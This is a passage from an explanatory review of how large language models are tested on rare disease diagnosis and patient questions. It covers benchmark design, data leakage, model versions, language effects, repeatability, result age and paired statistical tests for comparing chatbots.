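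The task was also the reverse of diagnosis, in which a model must pick the right disease from thousands. When Groza and colleagues gave the models patients from Phenopacket Store, the right disease was among the first ten suggestions usually in no more than 10% of cases. They then loaded Claude's symptom lists into LIRICAL, a program that compares a patient with every disease in turn, in place of its usual expert-made data. The program found the right disease about as often with Claude's lists as with Orphanet's. Claude's knowledge was good enough for LIRICAL to use in diagnosis, though Claude itself could seldom use it to find the right disease.

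Rarity probably does lower diagnostic accuracy, but mainly where a disease is too new or too thinly documented for the model to have learned much about it, or where the model first suggests a better-known disease with similar symptoms. Prevalence is only a rough guide to either problem, because some ultra-rare diseases have distinctive signs and decades of literature, while some more common ones resemble several others.

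### How much the description gives away

The amount of information in each case may matter as much as the disease. Wang, Yang and Guo tested this by giving the models each case in two steps. The models first received the patient's history and offered three possible diagnoses, then received the examination and test results and gave a final answer.

| Correct diagnosis, of 28 cases each | COPD, history only | COPD, with results | Relapsing polychondritis, history only | Relapsing polychondritis, with results |
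|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 23 | 25 | 10 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 | 26 | 9 | 20 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25 | 26 | 3 | 7 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 25 | 23 | 2 | 8 |

Adding the results to the history raised Doubao's accuracy on the rare disease, relapsing polychondritis, from 36% to 79% and reduced the gap between its two diseases from 46 points to 11. A study that used only the history would have found that Doubao usually misses relapsing polychondritis, while one that included the results would have found the opposite. The results also widened the gap between Doubao and Kimi from seven cases to 15.

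Benchmarks vary just as much in how much information they give about each case. The Chinese cases, on which models did best, included routine laboratory tests. A record in Phenopacket Store is a list of 1 to 192 signs, with a median of 14 in the version that Groza and colleagues used. Nobody can diagnose a rare disease from one sign unless that sign is unique to the disease, so some of these cases are almost impossible to answer. RareBench avoids the worst such cases by requiring at least three symptoms.

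Giving a chatbot the full record instead of a list of symptoms does not always raise its score. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 75 hospital cases in both forms. It ranked the right disease first in 52.0% of them from the list and in 45.3% from the text of the record. The difference is only five patients, so it could be chance, but the researchers reasonably suggest that whoever writes the list has already picked out what matters. In a published case, that person usually also knew the diagnosis, and probably recorded the telling signs more carefully than a doctor who was still puzzled would have.

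Careful selection of cases can also raise the score. The team chose the 75 cases for their quality, with several patients for each of 16 diseases, and GPT-4 scored 52.0% on them, 20 percentage points higher than on RareBench as a whole.

Examination questions are even less like a real patient's case. *Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering* (Wang, Ran and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,360 multiple-choice questions on 205 diseases, taken from existing collections of medical examination questions. Llama-2-7B, a small early model, answered 36.4% correctly. On RareBench, where it had to name the disease without options, it scored 7.4%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, which accounts for much of the difference.

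Some of the questions have little to do with rare diseases as patients understand the term. One is about which bacterium most likely causes meningitis in an unvaccinated baby, and another is about what to tell a woman who became pregnant soon after a measles, mumps and rubella vaccination. A high score on such a set shows that a model can answer medical exam questions, but it is weak evidence that the model could help a family whose child has an unexplained illness.

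Few studies besides the one at the NIH Clinical Center have used patients' own written descriptions. Wang, Yang and Guo tried to approximate them by replacing technical terms in doctors' reports with everyday language, but this doesn't change the content. A reworded report still includes details such as swollen ear cartilage, which a patient might not connect with a cough, and leaves out unrelated complaints that a patient would have put first.

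### Several patients with the same disease

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that models tended to score higher on sets with several patients per disease than on sets with only one. RAMEDIS has about eight cases per disease, and MAC Medline has one. But Phenopacket Store also has seven or eight, and models got some of their lowest scores on it, so having several cases per disease isn't enough to make a set easy.

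Repeating the same diseases across cases makes the score depend on fewer diseases. A model that recognizes a disease in one patient will often recognize it in the next, and a model that has never learned about the disease will miss every case. In the version of Phenopacket Store that Groza and colleagues used, half of the diseases had five patients or fewer, but one had 462 of the 8,174 patients. That disease alone can move a model's score by almost 6 percentage points. In the examination set, one disease accounts for more than 100 of the 1,360 questions. Researchers could avoid this by calculating accuracy for each disease first and then averaging over diseases.

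Repeated diseases help much more directly when a system can look up solved cases. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a method that finds the three solved cases most similar to the patient and adds them to the prompt. On the 75 hospital cases, it raised the accuracy of GLM3-Turbo, an early Chinese model, from 21.3% to 72.0%. Three solved cases picked at random raised it only to 25.3%. Each of the 16 diseases had several patients, so the most similar solved case must often have had the same disease, leaving the model only to copy the diagnosis. DeepRare also gains from solved cases, scoring 39.5% on LIRICAL without its collection of 67,795 and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it, according to Nguyen, Gray and colleagues.

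This is fair, since doctors also learn from earlier patients. But the gain would be much smaller if no earlier patient in the collection had the same disease, as is usual with ultra-rare diseases.

### Data leakage

A test can also overstate a model's ability if the test cases or their answers were in its training data, a problem called data leakage. A model trained on a published case report may name the disease by matching the case to that report, and may do much worse with a new patient who has the same disease.

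Nguyen and colleagues judged the risk of leakage to be high for 18 of their 19 results, but they did not show that leakage had occurred. Most of the cases came from public databases or published articles, so they could have been in the models' training data. Outsiders usually can't check, because the companies that make the leading models don't disclose exactly what they train on.

The one exception was a system tested on MAC Medline, whose case reports date from after 2022. Scores there were lower than on RareBench, although the two have almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases. Leakage may well have inflated RareBench's scores, but journals also tend to publish unusual cases, which would lower the scores on MAC Medline. Two other results are hard to explain by leakage. GPT-4 did better on the 75 records from the Beijing hospital, which were not among RareBench's public sources, than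 on RareBench as a whole. And scores were low on Phenopacket Store, which consists entirely of published cases, so a model evidently doesn't remember every case it could have read.

Leakage can also happen during the test, if a system's search finds the article the case came from. Phenopacket Store adds another risk. Its files list the patient's disease-causing gene variant alongside the symptoms, so a researcher who gives a model the whole file, and not just the symptoms, comes close to giving it the diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 9,588 of these files and found an average of 1.1 such variants per file.

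MINT is the clearest example of how much a score can depend on training. In *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained MINT, a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using 6,522 patient records. For each patient, a second model that had also learned from photographs of patients' faces picked ten likely diseases and ten very unlikely ones, and the team trained MINT to favor the likely ones and avoid the others. They then tested it on 5,980 notes that other researchers had generated from Phenopacket Store records, and separated the diseases that appeared in the training records from those that did not.

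| Correct disease first | 72 diseases seen in training | 396 diseases not seen |
|---|---|---|
| MINT | 47.6% | 7.0% |
| Same base model with retrieved disease descriptions | 26.5% | 13.8% |

A single score for MINT would depend almost entirely on how many of the test diseases were in its training data. This overlap is not, strictly speaking, leakage, because the test notes came from a different source and training is meant to teach the model about diseases from earlier patients.

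The drop also overstates the effect of training, because the unseen diseases seem to have been harder for any system. The second system in the table looked up descriptions of diseases in two databases and had no training on patient records, but its accuracy still fell by about half. If MINT's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion, it would have scored about 25% on the unseen diseases. The remaining 18 points of its drop are a rough estimate of the effect of not training on those diseases.

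Wang, Wu and colleagues found that the loss likely occurred because MINT's training had taught it to choose from a list of roughly 520 diseases that left out most of the right answers. Of the 396 unseen diseases, 377 never appeared in the training as either likely or unlikely diseases. The researchers recommend combining such a model with a search of disease descriptions.

RareSeek, another model with extra training, also scored lower on new cases. It scored 68.4% on records from the institution that supplied its training data and 39.2% on RareBench.

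Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping whole diseases out of the training data, not just individual patients, and testing on those diseases separately. The developers of liteOdyssey did this when they wrote its instructions, leaving out 679 of the diseases in the final test. The system ranked the right disease first in 59.0% of cases of those diseases, compared with 59.3% of all cases, which indicates that the instructions weren't tailored to the practice diseases. But Nguyen, Gray and colleagues couldn't control what GPT-5.4 had been trained on, and both of their public test sets were online.

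## Which version of a chatbot was tested, and under what settings

Companies sell several models under one product name, and the same model can give different answers depending on how a person accesses it. Yu and colleagues' study of rare blood diseases tested "ChatGPT" with two models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, which came first and fifth of seven. Today's names are no more precise. "Gemini 4" covers at least two models, Argon and Neon. Argon scored level with Claude Fable 5.1 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues reviewed Neon in November (2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

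### Perplexity with search on and off

Perplexity is built around web search, but two of the studies described earlier set it up in opposite ways. Jeon and colleagues used its "Web mode", one of several modes then available. Sönmez and colleagues report that they turned off browsing and retrieval in all ten chatbots, including Perplexity Pro, before asking about MOGAD.

The Korean result applies to the web mode as a paying user would have used it in Korean in autumn 2024. Jeon and colleagues point out that other modes may draw on different sources. The academic mode, for instance, might have avoided the personal blogs that led to the errors about ROHHAD.

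The MOGAD result is harder to interpret. With search off, Perplexity is a language model answering from memory, which is not how most people use it. A poor answer would then be evidence against the model, which the paper doesn't name, but not necessarily against the product. It is also unclear whether search was off. Sönmez and colleagues describe Perplexity's confusion of "MOGAD" with "Monad" as a retrieval error, which would require search, although a model can invent citations without it. The answer is therefore weak evidence about Perplexity with or without search.

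Sönmez and colleagues also compared five "search-focused" products (Perplexity, Copilot, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini) with five "conversation-focused" ones. The conversation-focused group scored higher on showing sources, with a median Web Resource Rating of 26.8% against 19.6%. If search was off, this comparison doesn't measure how search affects citations.

### Model version and subscription

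When Zampatti and colleagues described diseases by their common signs, GPT-4 named 9 of 12, while the older GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o each named 8. A difference of one case could easily be chance, so this small test provides no evidence that newer versions are more accurate.

Published scores often come from paid versions. Jeon and colleagues used the highest tier of each chatbot. OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans but not the free one. Someone who reads that "ChatGPT" did well and then opens the free app may be using a different model than the one tested.

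It is unclear how much the choice between free and paid versions matters for questions about rare diseases. In the MOGAD study, the paid version of Claude scored higher on DISCERN than the free one, but the paid version of ChatGPT scored slightly lower than its free one. Each comparison used only one answer per version.

### App, programming interface and prompt

Researchers who use a programming interface can choose a dated version of a model and often set its temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. App users usually can't do either. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, used a version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024, so the model stayed the same over six months of queries.

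*Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 90.1% for "ChatGPT-4o". The researchers used the model through the programming interface, without the app's hidden instructions, so the result may not apply to the app.

Both teams' prompts contained a hint. Zhong and colleagues told the model to answer as a doctor specializing in rare diseases and asked which rare disease was most likely. Chimirri and colleagues told it that the patient had a genetic disease. Patients typing in unexplained symptoms can't supply that information. The hint probably raised the scores, because without it models can mistakenly choose a common disease over a rare one. To imitate ordinary users, Jeon and colleagues avoided optimized prompts. They acknowledge that specialized prompts might have produced better answers.

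Earlier conversation can also affect an answer, since a chatbot usually processes previous messages along with the new one. Zhong and colleagues removed the history before each case, and Sönmez and colleagues started new sessions. Jeon and colleagues put their 102 questions to each chatbot in sequence but didn't specify whether each question began a new chat. Patients often ask several questions in a row, but no study seems to have compared answers to the same rare disease questions with and without an earlier conversation.

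Web search can change the task a model performs. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* (2026) compares rare disease profiles written by four models. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and took in about 324,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per disease, roughly a hundred times as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek R1. Claude was largely summarizing documents, while the other two relied much more on their training, so a difference in quality could come from the documents rather than the models.

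The benefit of added text depends on what the text contains. Zhong and colleagues built a reference collection for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, from ChatGPT-4o's answers about the same 121 diseases, including its mistakes. Qwen's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 79.3%. The researchers counted a retrieval as correct when it repeated the main diagnosis in ChatGPT-4o's answer, which happened 85.9% of the time. The gain shows that a small model can use text it receives, but not how much an ordinary web search would help.

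### Language

Zhong and colleagues gave four open models the typical symptoms of 121 diseases from China's first official catalogue of rare diseases, in both Chinese and English. The models included Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. An answer counted as correct if the model named the disease, or a broader category containing it, as its main diagnosis or one of its five alternatives.

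| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 90.1% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.5% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Of the two small models, Llama 8B scored 20 percentage points higher than Qwen 7B in English but 20 points lower in Chinese. A Chinese hospital that chose between them using the English results would pick the one that did worse in Chinese.

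ChatGPT-4o's main diagnosis was correct for 94 of the 121 diseases, or 77.7%. The scores are high because each question was a textbook summary of one disease's typical symptoms and because the scoring was generous.

Chimirri and colleagues tested GPT-4o in ten languages on the cases of 4,917 patients from Phenopacket Store. It ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of cases in English, and the figure for the other nine languages ranged from 16.9% in Japanese to 20.6% in Dutch. English accounts for about 43% of web pages and Czech for 1%, so a much larger gap would not have been surprising.

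The percentages leave out cases in which GPT-4o returned no list of diagnoses, for example because it apologized and declined to answer. This happened once in English, 101 times in German, 108 times in Turkish and 247 times in Japanese, or about one Japanese query in 20. Counting these cases as failures lowers the Japanese score only from 16.9% to 16.1%.

The two studies seem to disagree about Llama 3.1 70B. In Zhong and colleagues' study, it scored 10 points lower in Chinese than in English. In Chimirri and colleagues' study, Meditron3, a medical model built on it, scored slightly higher in Chinese (16.5% against 15.4%). The language of the answer may explain the difference. Chimirri and colleagues asked for diagnoses in English whatever the language of the prompt. Zhong and colleagues wanted answers in Chinese, and Llama 70B often replied in English until they adjusted the prompt. The model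 may handle symptoms described in Chinese better than it names rare diseases in Chinese. Chance may also have contributed, since the 10-point drop comes from only 12 diseases.

Neither study tested chatbots on the way patients write. Chimirri and colleagues inserted expert translations of standard medical terms into fixed sentences. Zhong and colleagues translated the Chinese descriptions into English with DeepL, a translation program, and checked the translations. Slang, spelling mistakes and local names for symptoms may cause more trouble in some languages than others.

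### Asking the same question again

*Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of repeatability. The researchers gave 14 models 629 rare disease cases and asked which of 30 medical specialties the patient should visit first. Each model answered every case five times. They defined consistency as the share of answers that matched the model's most frequent answer for that case, so a model that chose neurology three times and ophthalmology twice would score 0.60.

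Claude Opus 4.5 was the most consistent, with an average of 0.965, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, at 0.779. Claude also had the highest accuracy, at 71.4%, but 899 of its 3,145 answers were still wrong. Its consistency score implies that about 109 answers differed from its usual one for the case. Even if all of those were wrong, the other 790 or so errors were answers Claude usually gave, so a patient who asked again to check a wrong answer would probably have got the same wrong specialty.

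Choosing from a fixed list probably makes models look more stable than they are when they write freely. Song and colleagues also set the temperature at 0.3, lower than the default of 1 that Chimirri and colleagues used for GPT-4o. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list ten possible diagnoses, its lists varied widely from run to run. Llama 3.1 8B refused to diagnose one of the 121 Chinese diseases, an inherited form of low blood sugar, but gave a diagnosis when Zhong and colleagues tried again with identical settings.

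Song and colleagues also compared models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before answering. The larger Qwen3 model scored 69.6% without reasoning and 66.7% with it, and reasoning took four times as long. The smaller Qwen3 model's score fell from 69.3% to 43.8% with reasoning. The researchers suggest that extra steps can amplify an early mistake when a model lacks the necessary knowledge. The smaller model's drop could also have a technical cause, such as answers that ended before naming a specialty. Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning slightly improved DeepSeek's diagnoses, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

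### Cases from a television series

Researchers need to give old and new models the same cases to measure progress between generations. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) used all 176 episodes of *House M.D.*, an American drama about a doctor who solves baffling cases.

| Model | Correct of 176 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29 | 16.5% |
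| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65 | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 38.6% |

Gupta and colleagues report a 2.3-fold improvement across generations, comparing GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google one. A fairer comparison, between GPT-4o mini and OpenAI's similarly small GPT-5 mini, gives nearly the same result, a 2.2-fold increase. But the ratio looks dramatic partly because the starting point was so low. The share of wrong diagnoses fell by about a quarter between the two OpenAI models, from 83.5% to 63.1%.

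The models also didn't receive the same case descriptions. Each model first turned episode summaries from a fan website into medical cases, then diagnosed the cases it had written. Some models' descriptions could have kept more of the useful clues or accidentally included the answer. Some of GPT-5 mini's advantage may therefore come from its case descriptions rather than its diagnoses.

Fictional cases are useful because they involve no private records, anyone can repeat the test, and the plots are meant to be difficult. But television writers choose symptoms for suspense, and no medical expert checked the symptom-diagnosis pairs that Gupta and colleagues extracted. Some episodes end in common conditions such as a heart attack or meningitis, which the models diagnosed more easily than the rare ones. The answers have also been online for years. A model trained on a description of the episode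 in which a 27-year-old man loses his voice and collapses at his wedding might recognize the plot. The scores suggest that the models hadn't memorized most of the answers, but newer models could have memorized more of them than older ones.

The scores are also uncertain because a program compared the spelling of disease names and could miss a correct synonym. The test suggests that newer models got better at this kind of puzzle, but it can't show how often any of them would misdiagnose a real patient.

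Other evidence of progress is less dramatic. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports that newer models generally did better on a test of clinical reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 64%, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 both scored 78%. The test wasn't specific to rare diseases.

### How old the results are

Results are out of date partly because of the time between testing and publication. The table counts this delay from the end of testing or, for the amyloidosis study, from the date of the chatbot version.

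| Study | Tested | Published | Delay | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues (amyloidosis) | February–March 2023 | 2024 | At least 9 months | 44 months |
| Jeon and colleagues | September–October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | 26 months |
| Cohen and colleagues (retina) | January 2025 | 2026 | At least 11 months | 22 months |
| Chimirri and colleagues | November 2024–May 2025 | October 2025 | 5 months | 18 months |
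| Sönmez and colleagues | May 2025 | April 2026 | 11 months | 18 months |

Preprints make results available sooner. An early version of the ten-language study, *Consistent Performance of GPT-4o in Rare Disease Diagnosis Across Nine Languages*, appeared in February 2025, more than seven months before the journal version. Reese and colleagues' comparison with Exomiser was available as a preprint in 2024 but didn't appear in a journal until February 2026. But Ying and colleagues published their study of fibrous dysplasia within four months of testing.

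Researchers may also start with a model that is already old, or see it overtaken before they publish. In a December 2025 paper, Groza and colleagues describe GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 as "leading" models, although GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were already available. In *RareLens*, a July 2026 study of 8,567 rare disease cases, the strongest general model was GPT-5, released almost a year earlier. GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in 57.1% of cases using the information available at a first visit, and in 81.0% once test results were added.

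No study seems to have published rare disease results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any version of Gemini 4. The newest models with results for naming rare diseases include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are now the strongest public models, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which uses an index of general ability from the research organization Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on that index in November. Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October.

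The closest substitute is Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a test of general medical safety that scores models on 900 cases according to whether they escalate serious problems without raising the alarm over benign ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, but it isn't statistically distinguishable from the scores of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and two other models. The scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna aren't statistically distinguishable either, though Luna cost about a fiftieth as much to run. This is some reassurance for people who use cheaper models, but recognizing an emergency is a different task from explaining how a rare disease is inherited.

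### What an old result still tells a reader

An old study remains useful for its method and for the kinds of error it found. For example, Claude's wrong answer about Down syndrome is a reason to check whether any chatbot has asked for the information it needs before estimating a risk, even if current models no longer make that mistake. Perplexity's false claim about prenatal treatment in South Korea is a reason to check whether a treatment is available locally.

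The old error rate probably overstates how often the strongest current models make mistakes, because newer models are usually better. But users may still see more errors than the study found if they get a smaller model on a free plan, or use a search setting or language that the study didn't test. The ranking of the chatbots may also have changed, since companies update their models at different times.

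Some findings remain useful after the model is replaced. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study in which experts used one of the company's reasoning models to re-examine 376 unsolved cases and found leads for 18 diagnoses. A later model might find more or fewer in another group of children, but that wouldn't change any diagnosis a family had already received this way.

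## When one chatbot can be called more accurate than another

"ChatGPT is more accurate than Claude" is a claim about questions that people have yet to ask, but the evidence for it is a limited set of answers that raters have already scored. The claim follows from the scores only if five things are true:

1. Both chatbots answered the same questions.
2. The raters used the same scale, with the same rule for what counts as accurate.
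3. The same people scored both chatbots without knowing which had written which answer.
4. The gap is larger than the choice of questions, the raters or the luck of a single run could produce.
5. The questions resemble what people with rare diseases ask.

Two equally accurate chatbots can get different scores when studies use different questions, scales or raters, and a small difference can be due to chance. Even a real difference may disappear on the questions patients ask if the test used other kinds of questions.

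### Questions, scale and raters

The comparisons in three of the studies described earlier meet some of these conditions but not others. One is the German rheumatology study by Kremer and colleagues, *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*.

| Study | Questions | Who chose them | Raters | Times each question was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
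| Jeon and colleagues | 102 | The researchers | 4 | Once |
| Kremer and colleagues | 80 | Patient organizations | 5 physicians, plus 5 patients per disease | Once |
| Sönmez and colleagues | 1 | The researchers, from Google searches | 7 | Once |

In all three studies, every chatbot was given the same questions and judged by the same panel, which makes them better evidence than two separate studies of two chatbots. But if a system leaves some questions unanswered, the comparison may not cover the same questions for every system. Kremer and colleagues ranked Google Search last on the eight questions it didn't answer, but left those questions out when comparing correctness. Leaving them out means a system isn't penalized for answering only the easy questions.

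Many studies don't report whether the raters knew which system they were scoring. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people scored a language model's output. Only 41 reported blinding the raters, 20 reported not blinding them, and most of the rest gave no information. Some researchers now remove more than the chatbot's name. For *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of bone stress injuries, the team also cut each model's stock opening and closing phrases and its reference lists.

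### What counts as one observation

Jeon and colleagues collected 408 ratings for each chatbot, but each chatbot wrote only 102 answers, and four raters scored each one. If an answer contains a serious error, all four scores will probably be low. The extra ratings make the score for that answer more reliable, but they add no information about how the chatbot handles other questions.

How much four ratings are worth depends on how closely the raters agree. If r is the agreement between single raters (the intraclass correlation), then k ratings of each answer are worth

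effective number of ratings = total ratings ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r were 0, the 408 ratings would count as 408 independent ratings. At an r of 0.5 they would count as 163, and with perfect agreement they would count as 102. Agreement lowers the number because a second rating that always matches the first adds no information.

The MOGAD study by Sönmez and colleagues is the extreme case because it used only one question. Ratings from seven neurologists can establish quite well how good those ten chatbot answers were, but not how the same chatbots would answer a question about relapses or pregnancy, and adding more neurologists wouldn't help.

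Studies outside medicine often ignore this kind of grouping too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. (A standard error is the typical distance between a study's result and the result it would get with unlimited data.) *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, reports that the true standard error can be more than three times as large when researchers sample the same question repeatedly.

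The questions are also not always independent observations. Perplexity's two scores of 1.00 on the ROHHAD questions, for example, came from a single mistake. The 102 questions cover only four diseases, so for a claim about rare diseases in general, the study has closer to four observations than to 102.

### The Korean scores reworked

Jeon and colleagues published the mean and standard deviation of each chatbot's ratings, which is enough for a rough check of which gaps could be due to chance. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for four of the six gaps under two assumptions. The first is that all 408 ratings are independent, which is too optimistic. The second is that the raters agree so closely that each answer counts only once, which is probably too pessimistic. Both calculations treat the questions as a random sample and ignore that all the chatbots answered the same ones.

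| Gap in mean score | Size | 408 independent ratings | 102 independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT over Gemini | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.19 | −0.11 to 0.29 |
| ChatGPT over Claude | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.22 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| Gemini over Claude | 0.02 | −0.09 to 0.13 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
| Claude over Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.56 to 1.00 |

Only Perplexity's gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, and it remains so under the pessimistic assumption. The ROHHAD mistake doesn't account for the gap, since dropping both ROHHAD questions would raise Perplexity's mean only from 3.35 to 3.40. ChatGPT's lead over Claude is borderline if the 408 ratings are treated as independent, and well within chance if only the 102 answers are.

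Both chatbots answered the same questions, so if they tended to do well and badly on the same ones, the difference between their scores would be less uncertain than these intervals suggest. On the pessimistic assumption, however, ChatGPT's lead would be statistically significant only if their scores had a correlation of at least about 0.74 across questions. That seems unlikely, because their worst answers rarely fell on the same question.

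The intervals don't account for raters' own preferences, such as whether they like Claude's concise style. If such preferences typically shifted a rater's view of the gap between two chatbots by 0.2 points, they would contribute about 0.1 to the standard error when averaged over four raters, nearly as much as the questions do (0.11). The gap between Claude and Perplexity would still be about five times the combined standard error.

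These results don't prove that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were equally accurate. On the pessimistic assumption, ChatGPT could have been anywhere from 0.1 points worse than Claude to 0.3 points better. To show that two chatbots are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval falls inside that range.

### The luck of a single run

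According to *evalci*, a model's score can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. None of the three studies in the first table asked any question more than once, so none measured this variation.

Whether one chatbot can be called more accurate than another depends on what the comparison is about. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from variation between runs, from data noise, which comes from which questions happened to be in the test. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, its score on a test of 100 randomly chosen questions will typically miss 80% by about 4 points. At one extreme, the chatbot has an 80% chance of getting each question right, so the error is all prediction noise, and asking each question several times would reduce it. At the other, it always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest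 wrong, so the error is all data noise, and repeating the same questions would not change it.

An interval calculated from the spread across questions, like those in the table above, therefore already accounts for chance variation in a chatbot's replies. For an average over 102 questions, asking each question once is a reasonable use of the raters' time. But one reply to one question isn't enough to separate a chatbot's usual quality from chance, so Claude 3.5's short answer about MOGAD may or may not have been typical of it.

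A simple check is to run the same chatbot twice, give raters both sets of answers under different labels, and see how far apart the scores are. Few studies of patients' questions seem to do this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a test of this kind, comparing two samples from one model. If the scores for two sets of ChatGPT answers differ by 0.1 points, a 0.11-point lead over Claude is weak evidence that ChatGPT is more accurate. The check requires raters to score one extra set of answers.

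### Tests that use the pairing

When two chatbots answer the same questions, it is most informative to compare them question by question. Some questions are harder than others, and a statistical test that compares only the averages treats that variation in difficulty as noise.

In a hypothetical example, chatbots A and B answer the same 100 questions. A gets 85 right, and B gets 75.

| | B right | B wrong |
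|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 10 |

McNemar's test ignores the 80 questions on which both were right or both wrong, because those can't show which chatbot is better. Of the other 20, only A was right on 15 and only B was right on 5. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so A's lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. A test that ignores the pairing and compares 85 of 100 with 75 of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant at that threshold.

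Pairing helps here because the two chatbots tend to miss the same questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on 32 or 33 questions instead of 20, and the paired test would do no better than the unpaired one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that a paired test can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired test can. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the differences between models, their standard errors, and the correlation between the models' scores.

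The Friedman test does a similar job for ratings on a scale. It ranks the chatbots within each question, then checks whether one tends to rank higher than the others. The Kruskal–Wallis test instead ranks all the ratings together, regardless of question, and checks whether one chatbot's ratings tend to rank higher. It therefore compares answers to hard questions with answers to easy ones.

Jeon and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test for their main comparison. This test ignores the pairing in the data, which tends to hide real differences. Their published standard error matches the one expected for 1,632 independent ratings, four for each of the 408 answers. Counting each rater separately, as this implies, tends to have the opposite effect, creating false differences. They did use a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to follow up differences within each disease.

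*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Acute-on-Chronic Pancreatitis* also put all its ratings, 780 from six chatbots, into one Kruskal–Wallis test. Claude was rated significantly higher than Gemini, although both had a median of 4. Ying and colleagues used the same test to compare the readability of answers about fibrous dysplasia, but entered only one value for each of the ten answers from each chatbot. Their analysis therefore ignored the pairing but did not inflate the number of observations.

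*A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* is a better example to follow. It put 75 questions based on a hypertension guideline to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, and two cardiologists agreed on one verdict for each answer. The researchers then compared all three chatbots with Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two systems. They planned to compare pairs of chatbots with McNemar's test only if the overall result was significant.

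Comparisons that use paired tests can still contain mistakes. *Evaluating the accuracy and communication quality of large language models* compared five chatbots on Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer of bone and soft tissue, using the Friedman and Wilcoxon tests. It reports that Claude scored slightly but significantly lower than ChatGPT (p = 0.046). Five chatbots make ten pairs, so at least one small p-value can easily occur by chance. A simple correction would require a p-value below 0.005, so this difference would not count as significant unless the published figure is already corrected. The paper also treats the lack of a significant difference between its two raters as proof of strong agreement, but two raters can have the same average score and still disagree about every answer.

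### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose raters mark each answer right or wrong, and two chatbots differ on a share q of the questions, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d at the usual 5% significance level, a paired test needs roughly this many questions:

n = (1.96 × √q + 0.84 × √(q − d²))² ÷ d²

If the two chatbots differ on 20% of questions, detecting a 5-point gap in accuracy, such as 85% against 80%, takes about 625 questions, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 155. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. An unpaired test of 85% against 80% would need about 900 questions for each chatbot.

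The formula also works in the other direction, giving the smallest gap that a question set of a given size can reliably detect.

| Questions | Smallest gap with 80% power | Study with a set of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 points | *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (diabetic nerve pain) |
| 80 | 14 points | Kremer and colleagues |
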